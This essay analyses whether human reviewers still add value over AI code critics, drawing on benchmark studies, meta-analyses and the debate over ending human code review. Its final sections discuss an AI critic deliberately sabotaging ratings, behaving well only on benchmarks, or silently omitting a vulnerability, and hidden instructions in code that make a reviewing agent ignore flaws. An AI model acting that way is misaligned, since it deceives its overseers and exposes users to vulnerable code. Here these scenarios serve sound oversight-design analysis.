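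Whether that is a bad bargain depends on what each error costs. Let m be the cost of a missed bug and w the cost of leaving a false comment in the list. The other letters are those of the editing model: T true and F false comments, of which the reviewer keeps the shares a and b, and A bugs that the reviewer adds. Editing does more harm than good when

m × [(1 − a)T − A] > w × (1 − b)F

and that is before counting the reviewer's time. For a reviewer who adds nothing, editing the weaker critic's list pays as long as a missed bug costs less than four false comments. Editing the stronger critic's list pays only if a missed bug costs less than half a false comment, which will rarely be true of anything worth calling a bug.

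This reviewer would lower the stronger critic's recall even if they always found the one bug it missed. They delete 1.5 true comments on average, so recall would fall from 0.90 to 0.85.

The reviewer therefore has to delete far more carefully. If missing a bug is as bad as keeping ten false comments, the reviewer can delete up to one in 15 true comments from the weaker critic's list before the deletions do more harm than good, but only one in 135 from the stronger critic's. If two people had to agree on each deletion and judged independently, they would delete only one in 36 true comments, but they would also delete fewer false ones. It is safer to delete only comments the reviewer has disproved, for instance by running the code, and to move doubtful ones to the bottom of the list.

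Real reviewers may also adjust without any rule. The developers in Tufano's experiment kept nearly every comment on the list that named all the inserted issues. That avoids losing recall, but a person who keeps everything contributes nothing to the list.

### Ninety patches that had passed their tests

Some current critics resemble the stronger critic in precision but not in recall. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches, or proposed fixes, that coding agents had written for the web framework Django. Every patch had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, but 55 were wrong by the study's labels, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests.

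Each model reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. The models could read the repository and run code, but had no access to the internet or to the stricter tests. Each review ended in a verdict to accept or reject the patch. (The table counts 15 unreadable verdicts as rejections.)

| Model | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected, of 35 (low / medium / high effort) |
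|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 / 26 / 25 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 / 33 / 27 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 / 35 / 28 | 2 / 7 / 4 |

In every setting, the models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Across all nine, they accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315. A person who overturned every unjustified rejection and did nothing else would have corrected 27 of the 317 errors.

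The sample exaggerates how far missed faults outnumber false alarms, because well over half of its patches were wrong. The researchers found that about one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests fail the stricter ones. Among 1,000 patches with that share of wrong ones, Opus at medium effort would accept 79 wrong patches and reject 48 correct ones. Haiku at medium effort would accept 106 wrong patches and reject 167 correct ones. Missed faults would still outnumber false alarms in seven of the nine settings, but the false-alarm rates are rough because the study included only 35 correct patches.

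Unlike CriticGPT's hallucinated bugs, most of the false alarms also described real defects. AI coders read the 27 unjustified rejections and found that 18 pointed to real defects that Django's official fix has too. Only one had a main complaint about a defect that does not occur, and the coders couldn't verify two others. Of the 232 rejecting reviews, justified or not, 216 included a reproduction, such as an input and the output it gave. A person editing such a list would spend little time checking whether a defect exists and more time deciding whether this patch should have fixed it.

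A person can sometimes catch a missed fault by reading the critic's comments, though not by deleting them. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the critic had described the defect that made the patch wrong but accepted the patch anyway. A person could have caught those faults by giving the comment more weight, without finding anything new. The editing model doesn't account for this because it assumes that a person only keeps or deletes each comment. In another 106 of the 290, the critic raised no concern, so a person would have had to find the fault unaided.

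There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures:

- For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not require what the stricter test checks, so accepting them may have been defensible. Without those patches, the settings accepted between 35% and 74% of the wrong ones, which is still far above the false-alarm rates. A single AI coder made this judgement after the main study.
- The researchers changed 11 labels after collecting the reviews. Eight wrong patches became correct and three correct ones became wrong. Under the original labels the models did worse, accepting 55–80% of the wrong patches.
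- Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that puts this kind of AI review in front of every code change, and Zhang is a member of the project. The results hardly flatter such a tool.

Opus had also memorized many of Django's official fixes, and it accepted wrong patches more often when its reviews drew on that memory (71% versus 46%). The rates could be quite different on new private code.

False rejections sometimes outnumber missed faults. In Mahmud's hardware benchmark, the twelve models together rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Haiku 5.5, which was tested in both studies, missed 3.5% of the hardware bugs in its standard setting but accepted at least half of the wrong Django patches at every effort level. The way the bugs were selected probably explains much of this difference. The hardware bugs had all failed their designs' tests, while the wrong Django patches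 had all passed the benchmark's tests. A Django patch also belongs to a much larger program.

A person who filters out false alarms would still help the weaker models in Mahmud's study, but changing the prompt prevented many of those false alarms. When Mahmud had the models trace the logic before giving a verdict instead of after, three of the weaker ones gained 11 to 16 percentage points in accuracy, mostly because they rejected fewer correct modules.

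### How many bugs people still add

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* has the best evidence on how fast the human contribution is shrinking. Between February and July 2026, the share of open-source bugs that the best agent named in its top five comments rose from 47.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 71.9% (Claude Opus 5). The researchers collected about as many bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging as bugs found later, so the human reviewers' share was set at about half. Together, the human reviewers and Opus 5 caught 82.1% of the bugs.

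The published figures allow the same calculation for the older model.

| Agent | Agent alone | Pooled with people's finds | Added by people | Share of the agent's misses that people had found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 47.7% | 68% | 20 points | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 71.9% | 82% | 10 points | 36% |

People's contribution halved in five months. The main reason seems to be that there was less left to find, since people found nearly the same share of what each agent missed (last column). If the remaining bugs had been hard for everyone, that share should have dropped sharply.

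These numbers are calculated from old reviews, so they describe pooling and don't show what people would find after reading the agent's list. The 50% also results from how the researchers built the benchmark, which omits bugs that nobody found.

*CodeReviewBench* (2026) shows how much a list of known issues can leave out. It compiled the issues in the same 50 code changes several times, and each pass found real issues that the previous one had missed, with no sign of levelling off. Six issues on its list were missed by all 20 of the review tools it tracked, while at least three tools agreed on each of 41 groups of concerns that were not on the list.

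Recall also depends heavily on the test. The strongest agents in *CR-Bench-v2*, published in November 2026, found only about a third of the known defects. In the "lights-off" study, agents scored up to 25.5 points lower on company codebases than on open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the company code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source code. A reviewer who knows the system might add more than 10 points on company code, but the researchers published no comparison with people for it.

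People and agents differed in how many bugs they caught and in which kinds. Human reviewers did better than agents on bugs that make code hard to maintain, but worse on severe bugs and bugs that make software unreliable. If that pattern holds, the 10 points that people add are probably worth less than 10 points of average bugs to someone who mainly worries about crashes, and more to someone who has to maintain the code for years.

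### When a team beats its better member

Researchers have compared people, AI and the two together on many tasks besides code review. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

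The result depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Teams beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one cited set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People correctly judged 55% of the hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy its answers. They correctly classified 81% of the birds alone and 90% with help.

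Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the editing model, these people would have a high a and a low b. If so, as a critic becomes better than its reviewers, their deletions should get worse relative to its comments, and they will also have fewer false comments to delete.

Most of these experiments used AI systems that preceded today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search, read and calculate. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). So although models had improved over several years, teams had not improved relative to what the models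 could do alone.

People may still add something in code review. In the 2024 analysis, the losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). Tasks with open-ended answers showed a small gain (g = 0.19), though it could be due to chance. Keeping or deleting a comment is a choice between fixed options, while searching code for unlisted bugs is open-ended. This distinction fits the CriticGPT result only loosely, because choosing which comments to keep did improve precision there.

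In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an editor does with a critic's list. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI divided the work, but this is a correlation across very different experiments, and the researchers treat it as an idea to test. It is consistent with the usability study in which inspectors and a model searched separately.

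### The case for ending human review

If people add less each year and teams tend to do worse than a superior AI, a company might reasonably ask whether people should still review code. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that for most changes they shouldn't. The essay offers no new experiment. It argues that agents can serve each accepted purpose of review (finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes) more cheaply. Developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and bugs that only a person would catch are becoming rarer.

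Monperrus also criticizes most companies' compromise, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it. Agents write faster than people can read, so the queue grows, and people under pressure approve whatever looks right. The company then pays for review without getting the assurance it should provide. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review the code, with human approval kept for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

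Some evidence supports the charge of rubber-stamping. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written changes to open-source projects in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell by half. Comments on particular lines also became rarer, especially among people whose approval rates had risen. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

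But the agents were also improving, so a sensible reviewer would approve more of their work and comment on it less. Yu and colleagues did not measure how many bugs the code contained, so they can't tell justified trust from carelessness. They favour carelessness as the explanation because comments fell as approvals rose. That seems too strong, since better code would produce the same pattern. Reviewers also approved 37% of changes, so they were not simply approving everything.

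*CodeReviewBench* reports that more than half of the code changes that a bot reviews have no human activity afterwards. This shows that people find relying on the bot acceptable, but not that it is safe.

Monperrus's comparison of agents with people is well supported for finding defects. Agents scored 71.9% on open-source bugs and people scored 50%, a large lead even allowing for how the researchers constructed the human figure. The essay's own evidence is weaker because it comes mainly from SWE-bench, which measures whether agents can fix bugs. *CodeReviewBench* also notes that OpenAI retired the Verified version of SWE-bench in February 2026 after models reproduced its solutions from memory.

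The Django study is harder to reconcile with the claim that an agent's approval is enough for routine changes. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, 9% of those Opus accepts at medium effort are still wrong. No people reviewed the same patches, so the study can't show that people would have done better. Its results can, however, be used to check the two safeguards Monperrus proposes.

One safeguard is to require several agents to agree. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their errors were independent, about 13 patches would have been accepted by both, but 21 were. Models from different companies might share fewer errors. But in Mahmud's study, a majority vote among three companies' models only matched the best single model. Asking one model five times didn't help either, because it gave the same verdict every time on more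 than 90% of items.

The other safeguard is to call in a person when an agent flags uncertainty. In 184 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model had hedged or mentioned a specific concern. Sending all such cases to a person would give them a chance to catch 63% of the missed faults. Shen and colleagues did not count how often the models made similar remarks about correct patches, so the person's workload could range from a modest share of the queue to nearly all of it.

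### What detection leaves out

Allspaw, an engineer who works on how people keep complex systems running, objects to the way Monperrus frames the question. Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, calls this framing the "substitution myth", the idea that if you can divide a person's work into functions and show that a machine can perform each one, the person is redundant. Dividing the work this way leaves out whatever the person did to connect the functions.

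Several of Allspaw's examples of what reviewers add would never appear in a count of bugs. When an experienced engineer doesn't understand a change, that confusion is evidence that the code is too complicated, and a model that can process any code gives no such signal. A reviewer may ask whether the change is needed, or whether it treats only a symptom. Reviewers also know things that no repository records, such as last week's outage or a lawyer's instruction to stop logging certain data. Allspaw also thinks that someone accountable for an approval reads more carefully than an agent with nothing at stake.

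The point about context has the most support. Agents do worse on company code, where more bugs depend on knowledge of the wider project. Developers often rejected CodeRabbit's comments because the code was a deliberate compromise or a matter of style. In the Django study, the annotators judged that 17 of the 27 unjustified rejections went beyond what the patch was for, although they often disagreed about this at first. These are mistakes about what people wanted, and a model could avoid some of them if people wrote more of it down.

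Monperrus argues that teams should settle architecture in design documents and dedicated reviews before anyone writes the code, because reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on surface matters. But that earlier discussion seems to be declining. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 56% of surveyed developers agreed that authors discuss a change's design in advance less than they did before AI-assisted coding, while 15% disagreed. A company that dropped human review without restoring that discussion could end up with nobody asking whether a change should be made at all.

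Allspaw's other claims have weaker support. He writes that agents are poor at noticing what is missing, such as error handling that should have changed along with an interface. The Claude models reported some missing functionality in the Django patches, and nobody has compared them with people on this. Responsibility also doesn't seem to guarantee attention. The people Yu and colleagues followed were approving changes under their own accounts, and they still commented less over time. Allspaw's essay contains no measurements, so his case for the value of a colleague's confusion, or of two people coming to understand a program together, rests on experience.

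Monperrus and Allspaw agree on more than their titles suggest. Monperrus would keep people for decisions with lasting consequences, and concedes that teams would lose informal conversation, which pair programming and mentoring would have to replace. Allspaw never argues that people find more bugs. They disagree about whether a team can move the rest of a reviewer's work elsewhere, which can't be settled with a benchmark of known bugs.

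### Capability, values and trust

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers ask the same question about people who rate AI output for training and evaluation. By default, they expect AI alone to keep outperforming human-AI teams, and they accept that this would leave little reason to keep people in most decisions. They still expect people to be needed for oversight, for reasons of capability, values and trust.

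The capability argument for keeping human reviewers is that people may keep some strengths that AI lacks. AI performance is uneven, so people can do better on particular cases even where the AI is better on average. A mixed team may also be harder to fool, because an AI in training that learned to exploit one kind of rater's weaknesses would still face the other kind. A fact-checking experiment in the paper that makes this argument supports the first point, since sending people the uncertain cases raised accuracy. But two broader follow-ups found almost no gain, and AI assistance stopped helping raters once they had practised. The paper calls this complementarity between people and AI a "moving target", so a company that keeps reviewers for this reason should expect to check whether it still applies with each new model.

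People's values are a more durable reason to involve them, because people are right by definition about what they want and an AI can only predict their answer. This applies to less of code review than it may seem to, since whether an average uses the wrong divisor, for example, is not a matter of preference. But it often is a matter of preference whether a bug report about one kind of input also obliges the developer to handle another kind. The stricter Django tests raised that question for more than half of the wrong patches, and the person who filed the report could have answered it in a sentence. This is a reason to ask people about requirements, which is much less work than having them read every line.

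Trust is another reason to keep a person involved, and it doesn't depend on who is more accurate. A capable AI might deliberately sabotage the ratings it gives, and people have far more experience guarding against untrustworthy people than against untrustworthy models. High benchmark scores don't rule out sabotage, since a model could behave well on the benchmark and badly elsewhere. Monperrus acknowledges a related danger, that outsiders can hide instructions in a code change to make the reviewing agent ignore a vulnerability, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

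Editing a critic's list offers almost no protection against a critic that deliberately lets a vulnerability through, because the critic would leave that vulnerability off the list. Reading its remarks on approved patches wouldn't help either. To catch a deliberate omission, someone has to search the code without starting from the critic's output, and companies are giving up that kind of review because it takes so long.

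People could review a random sample of approved patches from scratch. Suppose 9% of approved patches are wrong, as in the example with Opus at medium effort, and people review 200. About 18 would be wrong, and reviewers who caught 30% of those would find about five. That would prevent very few bugs, but it would show that the critic was missing some, and the reviewers could then check whether the missed bugs had anything in common. A sample this small would probably miss a rare act of sabotage, so changes to the most sensitive code would still need a full independent review.
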